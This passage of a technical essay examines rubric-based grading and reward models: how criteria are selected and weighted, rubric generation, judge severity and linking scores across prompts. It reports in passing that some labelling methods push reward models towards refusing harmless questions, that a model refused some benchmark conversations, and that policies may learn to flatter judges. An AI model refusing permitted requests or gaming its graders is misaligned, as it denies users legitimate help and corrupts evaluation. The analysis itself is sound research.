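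The selected criteria gave the best overall score, but they beat the full set of 100 by only nine items. With them, the model got 16 more items right across two subsets and seven fewer across two others. Even if no other items switched between right and wrong, a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

The comparison also favours the selected criteria because Li and colleagues chose the settings on the same benchmark. Using 5 criteria scored 94.9, while using 1, 3, 10, 15, 20, 50 or 100 scored between 93.6 and 94.2. If short lists had a real advantage, 3 and 10 criteria should also have shown some of it. Similarly, the chosen similarity weight of 2 scored 94.9, while the other four weights scored between 92.6 and 94.2. Picking the best of several noisy results is another case of capitalization on chance.

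The drop in the "should respond" column is at least as important. The selected criteria made the reward model better at preferring refusals but worse at preferring helpful answers to harmless questions. Much of this drop doesn't show in the overall score because the benchmark has almost twice as many "should refuse" items as "should respond" items. If the two columns are weighted equally, the selected criteria's lead over all 100 criteria shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.3.

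Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they relabeled existing human preference data. They used up to 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset released by Anthropic, and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from their method.

| Pairs | Do Not Answer: method | Do Not Answer: humans | Should respond: method | Should respond: humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.7 | 76.1 | 91.6 | 95.8 |
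| 2,000 | 86.8 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| 5,000 | 90.1 | 72.8 | 89.6 | 94.0 |

Do Not Answer is a set of questions that a model should refuse. At every size, the method scored higher overall than human labels but four to five points lower on harmless questions. With 5,000 pairs, it would still lead by 0.8 points overall if refusing and responding counted equally.

The method also lowered the "should respond" score when starting from two other reward models, from 97.2 to 94.0 and from 89.6 to 85.4. Longer training on the 1,000 original pairs lowered it too, from 94.0 after one pass to 90.0 after four. We would expect this if the labels lean towards refusal and the model gradually learns to do the same.

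The selection rule could cause such a lean. When one response refuses and the other complies, many criteria about avoiding harm may show large gaps, while the few about usefulness show smaller ones. The five criteria with the largest gaps would then all concern harm. Training on all 100 criteria produced a much smaller drop, which suggests that the pool of criteria is not the only cause. One could test this directly by taking harmless prompts, each with one refusal and one good answer, and counting how often each labelling method prefers the refusal.

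### Weighting criteria by contrast

Reinforcement learning usually compares a group of responses instead of a pair, but the reasoning is similar. A criterion that all or none of the responses meet adds the same amount to each reward, and that amount cancels out when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average.

In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded responses to 1,300 prompts to see how common this is. Depending on the model and dataset, all responses met 17% to 26% of the criteria, and none met another 20% to 33%. The weights that people had assigned to the criteria were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied, and about half of the highest-weighted criteria showed no variation.

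Their method, POW3R, keeps every criterion but adjusts its weight. Within each category of the rubric, such as accuracy or style, it compares the standard deviation of a criterion's verdicts, g, with the category's weighted average, ḡ. The target for the adjustment is

0.5 + 0.5 × g/ḡ, limited to between 0.67 and 1.5

After each pass through the training prompts, the actual adjustment moves a fifth of the way to its target.

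Suppose a category has two criteria with equal weights. All 16 responses meet the first, and half of them meet the second. The targets are 0.67 for the first and 1.48 for the second. After one pass, the second criterion, which divides the responses, has 54% of the category's weight, and its share approaches 69% if the verdicts stay the same. The first criterion keeps the rest, so it will still count if the policy stops meeting it. The category's total weight does not change.

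Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widens the average spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%. The training algorithm then divides by this spread, so the widening itself can't help the policy. If the two criteria in the example were the whole rubric, the final advantages would be the same with or without POW3R. The method makes a difference only when several criteria separate the responses, because it changes the balance between those criteria.

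That change of balance seemed to help. The scores below are on a difficult subset of HealthBench, averaged over three training runs. "Category-balanced" training gives each category equal weight without POW3R's adjustments.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed weights | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
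| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

Balancing the categories accounts for some of the improvement over fixed weights, and POW3R adds another 0.8 to 2.2 points. The evaluation uses the original human weights, so the gain doesn't come from changing the target. However, training and evaluation use judges from the same family, and Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent error in the judge's verdicts would also shift the weights.

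*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) presents DIVA, which also gives more weight to criteria that distinguish the candidates, based on the variance of their scores. The paper reports an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Yazdani and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared several rewards for training the same policy. Averaged over their four datasets, the policy scored 73.8 with the ordinary points total, 74.7 with POW3R and 73.1 with DIVA. These were single runs, so the order could be partly luck.

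Weighting by variance can give too much weight to vague criteria. If a criterion is so vague that the judge effectively tosses a coin, it will divide the responses almost evenly. With eight responses, the expected variance of coin-toss verdicts is 0.22. A clear criterion that only two of the eight responses meet has a variance of 0.19, so the meaningless criterion would get more weight. POW3R's cap of 1.5 limits the damage. When Yazdani and colleagues corrupted the verdicts on 30% of the criteria, their own method, RRT, stayed closer to the uncorrupted result than POW3R or DIVA on every dataset.

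Comparing responses directly can reduce this weakness, but it requires more judgments. In *MatrixReward* (2026), the judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion, and the method derives the criterion's weight from how much the win rates vary. With eight responses, if the judge picks winners at random, each response's win rate is an average over seven comparisons and will usually be near one half. The variance of such win rates is only about a third of what a consistent ranking would produce. The method's worked example, with eight poems and four criteria, requires 112 comparisons instead of 32 separate verdicts. The weights in that example were fairly even, from 0.20 to 0.30.

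### Writing criteria from the differences

Selection can only use differences that some criterion in the pool covers. Other researchers have a model look at the responses and write new criteria for the differences it finds. Accidental differences are a problem for this method too, and the researchers' experiments include some useful tests of that problem.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that rubrics written before training can't anticipate everything a policy will learn to do. For example, a policy may start to praise its own answers as highly relevant, which can persuade a judge that they are. At each training step, the method pairs eight responses from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not cover, turns them into weighted criteria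 and removes duplicates. About eight new criteria remain, and the method adds them to the human-written ones.

The trained policies were evaluated on separate prompts using only human-written criteria, so a policy could not score higher just by satisfying criteria that the method had generated.

| Criteria used in training | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
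|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

(The last row is for the version that compares the current policy with the one from the previous step.)

The new criteria clearly helped, but most of the improvement on human criteria also appeared when the model wrote criteria from single responses. Comparing pairs added only 0.3 points on general prompts and 0.6 on expert ones. It added much more to the AlpacaEval win rate, but most of that extra gain disappeared after correcting for answer length. Length is one of the easiest differences to notice between responses, so criteria written from pairs may partly reward it.

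*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) goes further and trains the model that writes the criteria. This generator sees a group of responses from the current policy and writes a complete rubric of yes-or-no criteria. It earns a reward for criteria that divide the group, equal to the weighted average of

v(1 − v)

where v is the share of responses that meet a criterion. The reward is greatest when exactly half of them do.

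This reward doesn't depend on which half of the responses is better. Reversing every verdict would reverse the ranking but leave the reward unchanged. "Opens with a heading" and "gives a safe dose" earn the same reward if each divides the responses evenly.

DynamicRubric therefore adds a second reward based on *anchor responses*, whose order of quality is already known. For each prompt, the generator writes criteria from the current policy's responses, and a judge applies them to seven anchors withheld from the generator. This reward is higher if the resulting scores put the anchors in the right order. A criterion that fits only an accidental feature of the current policy's responses is unlikely to help rank the anchors correctly.

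Average accuracy on six benchmarks of preference judgments was 58.1 with both rewards, 56.9 without the anchors and 52.7 without the reward for dividing responses. Surprisingly, rewarding any division at all did nearly as well as the full method. This suggests that a language model asked for useful criteria mostly writes sensible ones even with no reward for getting the order right.

Accuracy overstates the value of separating responses, though. Before training, the generator scored 36.4% on one benchmark of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so ties evidently counted as errors. Breaking ties at random would raise such a score. On a benchmark that involves ranking several responses, training raised accuracy from 17.8% to 51.2%, but a measure of ranking quality that gives partial credit rose only from 0.894 to 0.898.

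The policies trained with these rubrics provide stronger evidence. A policy trained with DynamicRubric won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% for one trained on rubrics that a much larger model wrote from the prompt alone. Updating the generator as the policy changed also worked better than keeping an old one. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) retrains its generator only when the rewards no longer separate the responses.

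### Evidence from human judges

Educational researchers already have experience with choosing informative comparisons and then estimating reliability from the results. In *comparative judgement*, examiners look at two essays at a time and decide which is better, and a statistical model turns many such decisions into a scale of quality. Alastair Pollitt developed an adaptive version that pairs essays with similar estimated quality, because comparing essays of very different quality adds little information.

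Studies of the adaptive version reported very high reliability. The usual coefficient is

1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated qualities)

A value of 1 means that all the variation between essays is real, and 0 means that it is all error.

In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley tested this coefficient on completely random simulated judgements. The judgements were random, so the true value was zero, but adaptive pairing produced values above 0.8.

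Adaptive pairing can cause this by preserving the effects of early luck. Suppose an average essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, and its estimate rises to +1. With random pairing, its later opponents would average 0, so it would win about half of those comparisons and its estimate would fall back towards 0. With adaptive pairing, its later opponents also have estimates of about +1, many of them because of their own early luck. The essay still wins about half, but that is the predicted rate for an essay at +1 against opponents at +1, so its estimate stays there. The spread of the estimates therefore increases. The usual standard errors do not increase to match, because they treat each opponent's quality as known.

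The earlier result about ignoring the selection rule doesn't apply to a reliability coefficient, because the coefficient depends on how estimates would vary from sample to sample.

Pollitt replied in the same year, in *On "Reliability" Bias in ACJ*, that a simulation has to resemble a real exercise to be a valid test. Real essays differ in quality and real judges largely agree, so chance affects the results much less than it does with random data. This is a fair objection to treating 0.8 as the likely size of the error in practice.

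The inflation also occurs with real judges. In 2017, Sylvia Vitello and Tom Bramley reported a reliability of 0.97 for an adaptive exercise, compared with 0.82 when judges compared all the pairs. The non-adaptive scale was no less valid. A reliability of 0.97 implies that 3% of the variance is error, while 0.82 implies 18%, six times as much. The adaptive exercise still measured something real, but its reliability coefficient greatly overstated how well it did so.

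Criterion selection can go wrong in the same way. If a system chooses the criteria that most separate a set of responses, and is then evaluated on how well its scores separate the same responses, it will look good even when the differences are accidental. A wider spread of rewards, fewer ties or larger margins between preferred and rejected responses are therefore weak evidence that a selection method works.

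### Separating selection from scoring

Researchers on comparative judgement have considered several remedies, and each has a counterpart in rubric grading.

Pairing becomes less adaptive if judges compare random pairs for the first few rounds, or if the system pairs essays from a wider range of quality. POW3R's limits on its weights work similarly, and so would a rule that applies some of the criteria to every response.

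Judges can compare each new essay with a fixed reference set of essays whose quality is well established, so that a group of essays can't rise in the ranking together by luck. DynamicRubric's anchor responses serve this purpose if their ranking reflects what the score is meant to measure.

A better estimator can allow for uncertainty about the opponents, or pull noisy estimates towards the average. For criteria, this means shrinking each gap according to how noisy its scores are. Suppose real gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2. If a vague criterion shows a gap of 0.60 with a random error of 0.3, the gap should shrink to about 0.18, because only 31% of the variance, 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), is real. If a clear criterion shows a gap of 0.30 with a random error of 0.05, the gap shrinks only to 0.28. The clear criterion then ranks first, although its observed gap was half as large.

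In a split-half check, two separate groups of judges each run a complete exercise, and the correlation between their scales gives a more trustworthy estimate of reliability. The judges have to be split before judging starts, because if the results of a single adaptive exercise were divided afterwards, the pairings in both halves would depend on the same chance variation in the early judgements.

The split-half idea is especially easy to apply to criteria, because a judge can grade the same response twice. An evaluator can use the first set of scores to choose the criteria and the second to decide the label. Random errors in the first set then affect which criteria the evaluator uses, but can't push the label towards either response. In the example where all 100 gaps were noise, the new gaps on the five chosen criteria would average less than half a standard deviation, instead of about one.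 They would favor the same response as the original label only half the time.

Two sets of scores from the same judge both reflect its biases, so a second judge model is a better source for the fresh set. But fresh scores from either judge would not have revealed the bias towards refusal if both judges shared it. To detect a shared bias of this kind, the evaluator needs pairs in which people have already decided that the less cautious response is better.

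## Comparing scores that rest on different criteria

The response that recommends 390 mEq of bicarbonate scores 0.55 on its rubric. Adding easy criteria worth 11 points, such as "responds in English" and "discusses metabolic acidosis", would raise the same response's score to 0.70. A score therefore depends on the rubric as much as on the response. If two responses each score 0.70 on different rubrics, the one graded on harder criteria is probably better, but the scores don't show which one that is.

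Some methods deliberately make the criteria harder for some prompts than for others. In one step used to build *RubricHub* (2026), a dataset of generated rubrics, a language model reads two responses to a prompt and writes stricter criteria that the better response should pass and the weaker one should fail. A prompt whose sampled responses were excellent will therefore tend to get harder criteria than one whose responses were poor.

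Rescaling the scores solves only part of the problem. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, rescales each score so that the lowest possible score on that prompt's rubric becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose a rubric has 8 positive points and a 2-point penalty for an error, and a response earns 5 points and avoids the error. It scores 5/8, or 0.625, before rescaling. If the rubric instead awarded 2 points for avoiding the error, the same response would score 7/10. After rescaling, it scores 0.70 in both cases. This removes the difference caused by wording, but a rubric of easy criteria still produces higher scores than a rubric of hard ones.

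### Linking and anchors

Adaptive tests get their common scale from calibration. Each person in the calibration sample answers only part of the item pool, but the parts overlap, so the testing organisation can estimate every item's difficulty on one scale.

*Linking* puts results from two sets of items on one scale by using something the sets have in common. *Equating* is the strictest form of linking and makes scores from two versions of a test interchangeable. For rubrics, the common element can be an anchor criterion, which a judge applies to responses to many prompts.

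Suppose responses to prompt A meet 70% of its criteria and responses to prompt B meet 40% of its criteria. All criteria have a discrimination of 1, and we set the difficulty of A's criteria to 0, which puts the quality of A's responses at 0.85. The table shows three explanations for B's lower score.

| Explanation | Difficulty of B's criteria | Quality of B's responses | Share of B's criteria met | Share that would meet an anchor of difficulty 0 |
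|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker responses | 0 | −0.41 | 40% | 40% |
| Harder rubric | 1.25 | 0.85 | 40% | 70% |
| Better responses, much harder rubric | 2.00 | 1.59 | 40% | 83% |

Without an anchor, all three explanations predict the same verdicts, however many responses are graded. An anchor distinguishes them if it is equally difficult for both prompts.

Two separately fitted scales can differ in both unit and zero point. If q on prompt B's scale corresponds to τq + α on prompt A's, the anchors' difficulties convert the same way. Suppose two anchors have difficulties of −1 and 1 on A's scale and 0 and 1 on B's. Then τ is 2 and α is −1, so a response at 0.5 on B's scale is at 0 on A's.

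### Three kinds of comparison

Rubric scores don't need linking when they are used only to compare responses to the same prompt, graded by one judge on the same criteria. A hard rubric lowers all of those scores together. Preference labels and the group-based training described earlier rely on such comparisons. The training algorithm also shifts and rescales each group's rewards when it turns them into advantages.

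Comparing models over the same prompts also usually works. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) graded 20 models on the same 610 mental-health conversations, selected from HealthBench. Rubric difficulty varies between conversations, but every model faces the same mixture. The mixture still affects how much each conversation counts, since a rubric that every model passes can't change the ranking. And the prompts must be the same for every model. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the conversations and, with those refusals graded as they stood, came third with a score of 0.620. Leaving them out would raise its score to 0.631, above the leader's 0.627, but the two models would then have been graded on different conversations.

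Scores on different prompts are hard to compare when the prompts are graded on different criteria. With the same judge model, GPT-4.1 scored 0.483 on the mental-health conversations and 0.48 on HealthBench as a whole. It may be equally good at both, or it may be worse at mental health and have benefited from easier rubrics. A developer who keeps only training responses that score above 0.7 is also comparing scores across prompts, and may end up favoring prompts with easy rubrics.

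The models can't be used here to link scores from different rubrics. If all 20 do worse on one group of conversations, the rubrics may be stricter, or the questions may be harder so that the responses really are worse. We don't need to know which to rank the models, but we do to judge whether a response is good enough to use.

### Five criteria shared by every query

Schmidt and colleagues' method, Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, is a direct attempt at linking. It combines comparisons within each search query with criteria that apply to every query. The earlier worked examples used its five relevance criteria.

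For each query, a judge model reads documents in groups of ten and rates them from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the differences between ratings and converts them into preference probabilities, so a gap of 1 means a 73% preference. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's score from the results of many contests, combines these preferences into one tournament score per document. On the NanoBEIR search benchmarks, scoring 150 documents takes 216 calls per query. The tournament ranks documents finely, but its scores are only relative. Adding 10 to every score for a query would leave the preferences unchanged, so the best document for one query could be worse than the worst for another.

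The judge then checks the same documents against the five yes-or-no criteria, seeing each document about seven times. The method fits

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(τt + α − b)))

where t is the document's tournament score. The discrimination a and difficulty b belong to the criterion and are the same for every query. The scale τ and offset α belong to the query and are the same for all its documents and criteria. The document's position on the common scale is τt + α.

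The same gap in tournament scores can correspond to quite different gaps in pass rate, depending on the query's scale. The middle 90% of the estimated scales on NanoBEIR run from 0.86 to 2.72, about a threefold range, though some of that is estimation error. If a document has an even chance of passing the direct answer criterion, a document one tournament point above it would pass 73% of the time on a query with a scale of 0.86 and 96% of the time on a query with a scale of 2.72.

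These adjustments account for much of the variation in the verdicts. Predicting verdicts from each criterion's pass rate, rather than the overall pass rate, removes 7.6% of the squared error. Adding the tournament score removes another 33.2%, and adding each query's scale and offset removes a further 40.6%.

Schmidt and colleagues also collected 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators, who did not see the method's scores. Before calibration, the rank correlation between queries' average scores and their average human grades was 0.538. Calibration raised it to 0.795. The table gives the correlations for individual documents, pooled over queries. (BRIGHT contains searches that require reasoning, and ViDoRe v3 contains pages from business, government and educational documents.)

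| Score | NanoBEIR | BRIGHT | ViDoRe v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tournament score | 0.641 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Standardised within each query | 0.515 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Calibrated with shared criteria | 0.830 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

Standardising each query's scores to the same mean and spread made them less comparable than leaving them unchanged. It gives a query with several excellent documents the same average score as a query with none, even though the shared criteria can distinguish the two.

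Calibration can't change the order of documents within a query, because the scale is always positive. It also had little effect on comparisons between search systems on the same query. In the human study, using uncalibrated scores would have reversed the winner in only 7 of 289 such comparisons.

The improvement across queries may be smaller than those correlations imply, because the annotators answered questions designed to resemble the criteria. In an independent check against grades from assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, calibration raised the pooled correlation by 0.031 for the 2019 queries (with an interval that includes zero) and by 0.054 for the 2020 queries.

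The common scale has limits too. Scores are comparable only within one fit, and adding documents means fitting the model again, which can shift the earlier scores. If every document for a query fails every criterion, the prior largely determines that query's position on the scale. Most importantly, the five criteria suit general-purpose retrieval, where any query can have a document that answers it directly. Other criteria, such as whether a response gives a dose of bicarbonate, apply to only a few prompts.

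A rubric system could use prompt-specific criteria to rank the responses to each prompt and general criteria to place each prompt on the common scale. That scale would then partly reflect what the general criteria measure. If they cover clarity and caution, a set of clear, cautious responses that give wrong doses could score too high.

### Criteria reused where they apply

HealthBench combines criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation with a small set of consensus criteria that recur wherever they apply. It has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Its published score is calculated without linking. The score is the average, over conversations, of the points earned divided by the positive points available. This is adequate for ranking models that answered every conversation.

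The consensus criteria could put individual conversations on a common scale only if shared criteria connect the conversations. Conversations A and C can be linked indirectly through B if B shares one criterion with each. But if some conversations have only criteria about emergencies, others have only criteria about missing context, and none has both, the two groups remain on separate scales.

Each conversation would also need enough anchor verdicts. Suppose 20 models each answer a conversation that has two consensus criteria, both with a discrimination of 1. The 40 verdicts would provide at most 10 units of information about the conversation's offset, even if the responses' relative quality were known exactly and both criteria matched them perfectly. The standard error would therefore be at least 0.32, and larger if nearly every model passed the criteria. More responses would reduce it.

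*ClinConsensus* gives some idea of how much reuse such a design can produce. About 42% of its criteria belong to a single case, and about 60% are used in no more than 20 of its 2,500 cases. Linking looks feasible because the rest recur more widely and the benchmark has a bank of 73 consensus criteria to draw on. However, simple cases have proportionally more common criteria and complex cases have more specific ones, so the links are likely to be weakest for the complex cases, where a percentage score is also hardest to interpret.

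*ClinConsensus* uses the same number of criteria for every case, partly to make its thresholds comparable, but that does not make the criteria equally difficult. Its main threshold of 10 is based on physicians' own answers to 285 cases, which met 10.19 criteria on average. Half of those answers met between 6 and 14 criteria, but the totals don't show how much of that spread came from the physicians and how much from the rubrics.

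### Criteria that are harder for some responses

A criterion's difficulty can change even when its wording stays the same. "Advises urgent care when needed" is easy to meet when a patient describes crushing chest pain and harder when the only symptom is an unusual headache. This is *differential item functioning*, where a criterion is harder for one group of responses to meet than for another group of equal quality. The groups might be responses to different kinds of prompt, in different languages or from different models.

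A difference in pass rates isn't enough to show that a criterion is harder for one group of responses than for equally good responses in another, because one group may be better overall. The standard check compares responses with similar totals on the other criteria. Suppose that, among these matched responses, 60 of 100 in one group meet the criterion and 40 of 100 in the other. The odds of meeting it are 1.5 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.25. If the criterion has a discrimination of 1, this corresponds to a difference in difficulty of 0.81, the logarithm of 2.25. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure combines such comparisons over several levels of quality. However, the gap can vary with quality, or even reverse, and an average over levels might hide this.

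If one of two equally informative anchors is a full unit harder for prompt B, B's responses will score about half a unit too low. With five anchors, the error falls to about a fifth of a unit. Collecting more responses reduces random error but not this bias.

The check can't detect bias if every anchor is harder for B by the same amount, because the matched totals are then wrong too, and B's responses look worse than they are. Someone has to decide, from the content or from human grades on a common standard, that at least some anchors mean the same thing for both groups.

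Even Schmidt and colleagues' general criteria show signs of the problem. Thorough treatment was 3.41 units harder than a direct answer on NanoBEIR, but only 0.65 units harder on BRIGHT with the same judge. On the NIST-graded queries, matching the entity in the query was easier than providing useful information, the reverse of their order on NanoBEIR. The units differ somewhat between fits, but that can't explain the reversal.

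Schmidt and colleagues report that criterion parameters transfer between datasets. With parameters from the other NanoBEIR datasets, prediction error on a held-out dataset was 60.6% lower than with only each criterion's average pass rate. But the better predictions also used the tournament scores and a scale and offset fitted to the held-out queries, and these may account for much of the improvement. A stricter test would compare transferred parameters with parameters fitted to the held-out dataset.

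Differential functioning can also distort comparisons on a single prompt. If one model habitually ends with a summary, its responses may meet the criterion "states the main recommendation clearly" more often than equally good responses without a summary. This is a bias unless the summary is part of what the score should measure.

### Strict and lenient judges

A change of judge can look like a change in quality. The *many-facet Rasch model* handles this by adding a severity for each judge. For a yes-or-no verdict, the log-odds of "met" are

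latent quality − criterion difficulty − judge severity

If a response's quality equals a criterion's difficulty, a judge with severity 0.5 marks the criterion "met" 38% of the time, and a judge with severity −0.5 does so 62% of the time.

Flathers and colleagues had three judge models grade every response. The judges ranked the 20 models almost identically, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.926 to 0.947, but they differed in severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, while those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.045 and 0.032 below it. The 0.122 difference between the most lenient and the strictest judge is larger than the gap between the first and fifteenth models. A leaderboard that used different judges for different models could therefore be badly wrong, even though the judges agree on the order. Severity also explained an apparent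 bias in how judges scored their own responses. After correcting for severity, that bias fell to about zero.

A single number may not capture how two judges differ in their use of a rating scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two judges with a five-point scale, one of which uses all five scores while the other gives only 3, 4 or 5. The paper's model estimates separate thresholds between scores for each version of the judge's prompt, but a response's latent quality is the same across versions. The paper treats a substantially restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt halfway through a benchmark should therefore regrade some earlier responses with the new prompt to link the two halves' scores.

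Correcting for severity doesn't make judges interchangeable, because a single severity per judge can't correct differences that depend on the summary and the criterion. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted many-facet models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The rank correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only the three human experts and the seven largest models. They counted a summary as hard to judge if its ratings stayed far from the fitted model's predictions. For factual consistency, 75% of the summaries were hard for the language models to judge, compared with 51% for the people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%.

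Scores are hardest to compare when different judges check different criteria with no overlap. Suppose physicians check medical responses for clinical accuracy while crowd workers check their style, and the accuracy criteria have the lower pass rate. The accuracy criteria may be harder or the physicians may be stricter. We can't tell which from the verdicts, because they depend only on the sum of difficulty and severity. Having both groups check some of the same criteria on the same responses would separate the criteria's difficulty from the judges' severity.

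Preference labels have a similar problem. Suppose one response is warm but wrong and the other is curt but correct. A labeller told to judge warmth will choose the first, and a labeller told to judge accuracy will choose the second. Their disagreement would look like careless labelling, even though each applied the assigned criterion correctly. The majority label would depend on how many labellers were given each criterion.

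A correction for severity also assumes that severity stays fixed. *Examining the Impact of Examinee-Selected Constructed Response Items* (Patterson, 2013) cites a study in which examinees scored higher on less popular essay topics. The study's author suspected that raters grew frustrated reading so many essays on the popular topics and marked those essays more harshly.

### Letting examinees choose

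Exams that let students choose their questions are the classic case of scores that rest on different items. A chemistry exam that asks for three problems out of five has ten possible combinations. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991) point out in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* that each combination is in effect a separate test form. The forms need equating, but the usual procedures don't strictly apply when examinees choose the questions.

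Suppose strong students have ability 1 and weak students −1. The strong students recognise and choose an easy question of difficulty −1, and 88% of them pass. The weak students choose a question of difficulty 1, and 12% pass. An analyst who assumes that the two groups are equally able will conclude that the questions are four units apart instead of two. Adjusting for this would give both groups the same estimated ability, even though their real abilities are two units apart.

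Patterson describes a simulation of this kind by Eric Bradlow and Neal Thomas. When strong examinees nearly always chose the easier question and weak ones the harder, the estimated difficulties were too extreme and the ability estimates were biased. Random choice caused almost no bias. Real students may choose less systematically, but Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler (1998), in *Problem choice by test takers*, found that scores on Oregon's state assessment differed according to which of two problems students chose. They concluded that the scores would need some form of equating before being used for high-stakes decisions.

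Equating requires knowing how students would have done on the questions they skipped. To find out, Thissen, Wainer and Wang had examinees choose among multiple-choice questions and then answer all of them (*On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, 1993). They concluded that choice can be fair only when it is unnecessary. In a similar experiment that Patterson reviews, students who preferred the harder of two chemistry questions did better on the easier one.

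Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, call choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless what drives it is unrelated to the attribute being tested. They also conclude that portfolios can't be statistically equated, because there can be as many forms as examinees. Rubrics written entirely for individual prompts have the same weakness.

Some people defend letting examinees choose their questions. In another experiment that Patterson reviews, between 61% and 92% of examinees, depending on the topic, chose the essay topic on which they later scored higher. If an exam measures general skill at historical argument, the choice of period may not matter. But a candidate for a medical licence shouldn't be able to choose between stitching a wound and drawing blood, because a doctor must be able to do both.

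The same kind of choice arises when a response's content determines its criteria. Suppose a grader extracts the factual claims in each response and checks only those. A response with four safe claims, all correct, scores 100%. Another with ten claims, including the dose, gets eight right and scores 80%. The first response in effect gets an easier test because it says less. Judging both on the same full list of criteria would show whether it is better.

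## When the most informative criteria narrow what is measured

A common scale is little help if the selected criteria leave out part of what the score should measure. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to handle a toddler's mild fever. A good answer covers the likely causes, home care and the signs that call for a doctor. It is also accurate and does not suggest aspirin, which can trigger a rare but life-threatening illness in children. An evaluator who checks only the few most informative criteria may measure only coverage, then report a precise coverage score as a measure of medical quality.

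Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two general threats to the meaning of a score. In *construct underrepresentation*, the assessment is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, it is too broad, so the scores also depend on things outside the construct. For example, heavy reading demands in a science test make the test harder for poor readers who know the science. Clues in a question's format can have the opposite effect, helping some people answer without the knowledge.

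Whether a quality is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick gives the example of skill at communicating mathematical ideas. This skill is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that a US teachers' council set as a goal. Warmth is irrelevant to the medical accuracy of an answer but part of its helpfulness. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the score should measure before choosing criteria.

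### How a selector follows the majority

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria about coverage and two about accuracy, and that coverage and accuracy are separate qualities with a correlation of 0.3. A model with a single quality scale will mostly follow coverage, since most of the verdicts concern it. For simplicity, let the fitted scale match coverage exactly. If an accuracy criterion has discrimination a with respect to accuracy, and r is the correlation, its discrimination on the fitted scale is approximately

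a′ = ra / √(1 + (1 − r²)a²/2.89)

If both qualities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and every criterion has a discrimination of 1.5 on its own quality, the accuracy criteria have a discrimination of only 0.34 on the fitted scale. Their peak information is 0.03, compared with 0.56 for the coverage criteria. They look 19 times less informative, even though they measure accuracy as well as the coverage criteria measure coverage. If the correlation between the two qualities were 0.8, the ratio would be only 2.

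Differences in how much qualities vary have a similar effect. If responses vary twice as much in coverage as in accuracy, a coverage criterion that is as sharp as an accuracy criterion in absolute terms has twice the discrimination per standard deviation, and so four times the peak information. Choosing criteria for maximum information therefore favours the quality that varies most across responses and on which most criteria agree. Li and colleagues' safety labels, which leaned towards refusal, may be an example.

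Adaptive tests narrow what they measure in the same way. Choi and van der Linden (2017), in *Ensuring content validity of patient-reported outcomes*, simulated adaptive questionnaires drawn from a bank of fatigue items. Without content rules, the questionnaires varied widely in which parts of the bank they covered. Adding the rules made every questionnaire meet the content specification, with very little loss of efficiency.

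Nobody can catch the problem by reading the test beforehand. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* points out that subject experts normally review an exam before anyone takes it, but an adaptive test is assembled only as the examinee answers. Similarly, a physician can review one rubric but not a million different selections from it, so the physician has to approve the selection rules instead.

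### A rare, grave error

Even on a single quality scale, choosing criteria by maximum information tends to leave out those that catch disastrous responses. Suppose "does not recommend aspirin" has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −3. A response of quality 0 fails it about once in 400 times, so the verdict is nearly certain in advance and the criterion's information is only 0.01. For the same response, a criterion with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 has an information of 0.25.

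The aspirin criterion becomes more informative than the ordinary one only when the estimated quality falls below about −1.4. The usual rule would therefore apply it mainly to answers that already seem poor, and a thorough, well-written answer that recommends aspirin would not be checked for it.

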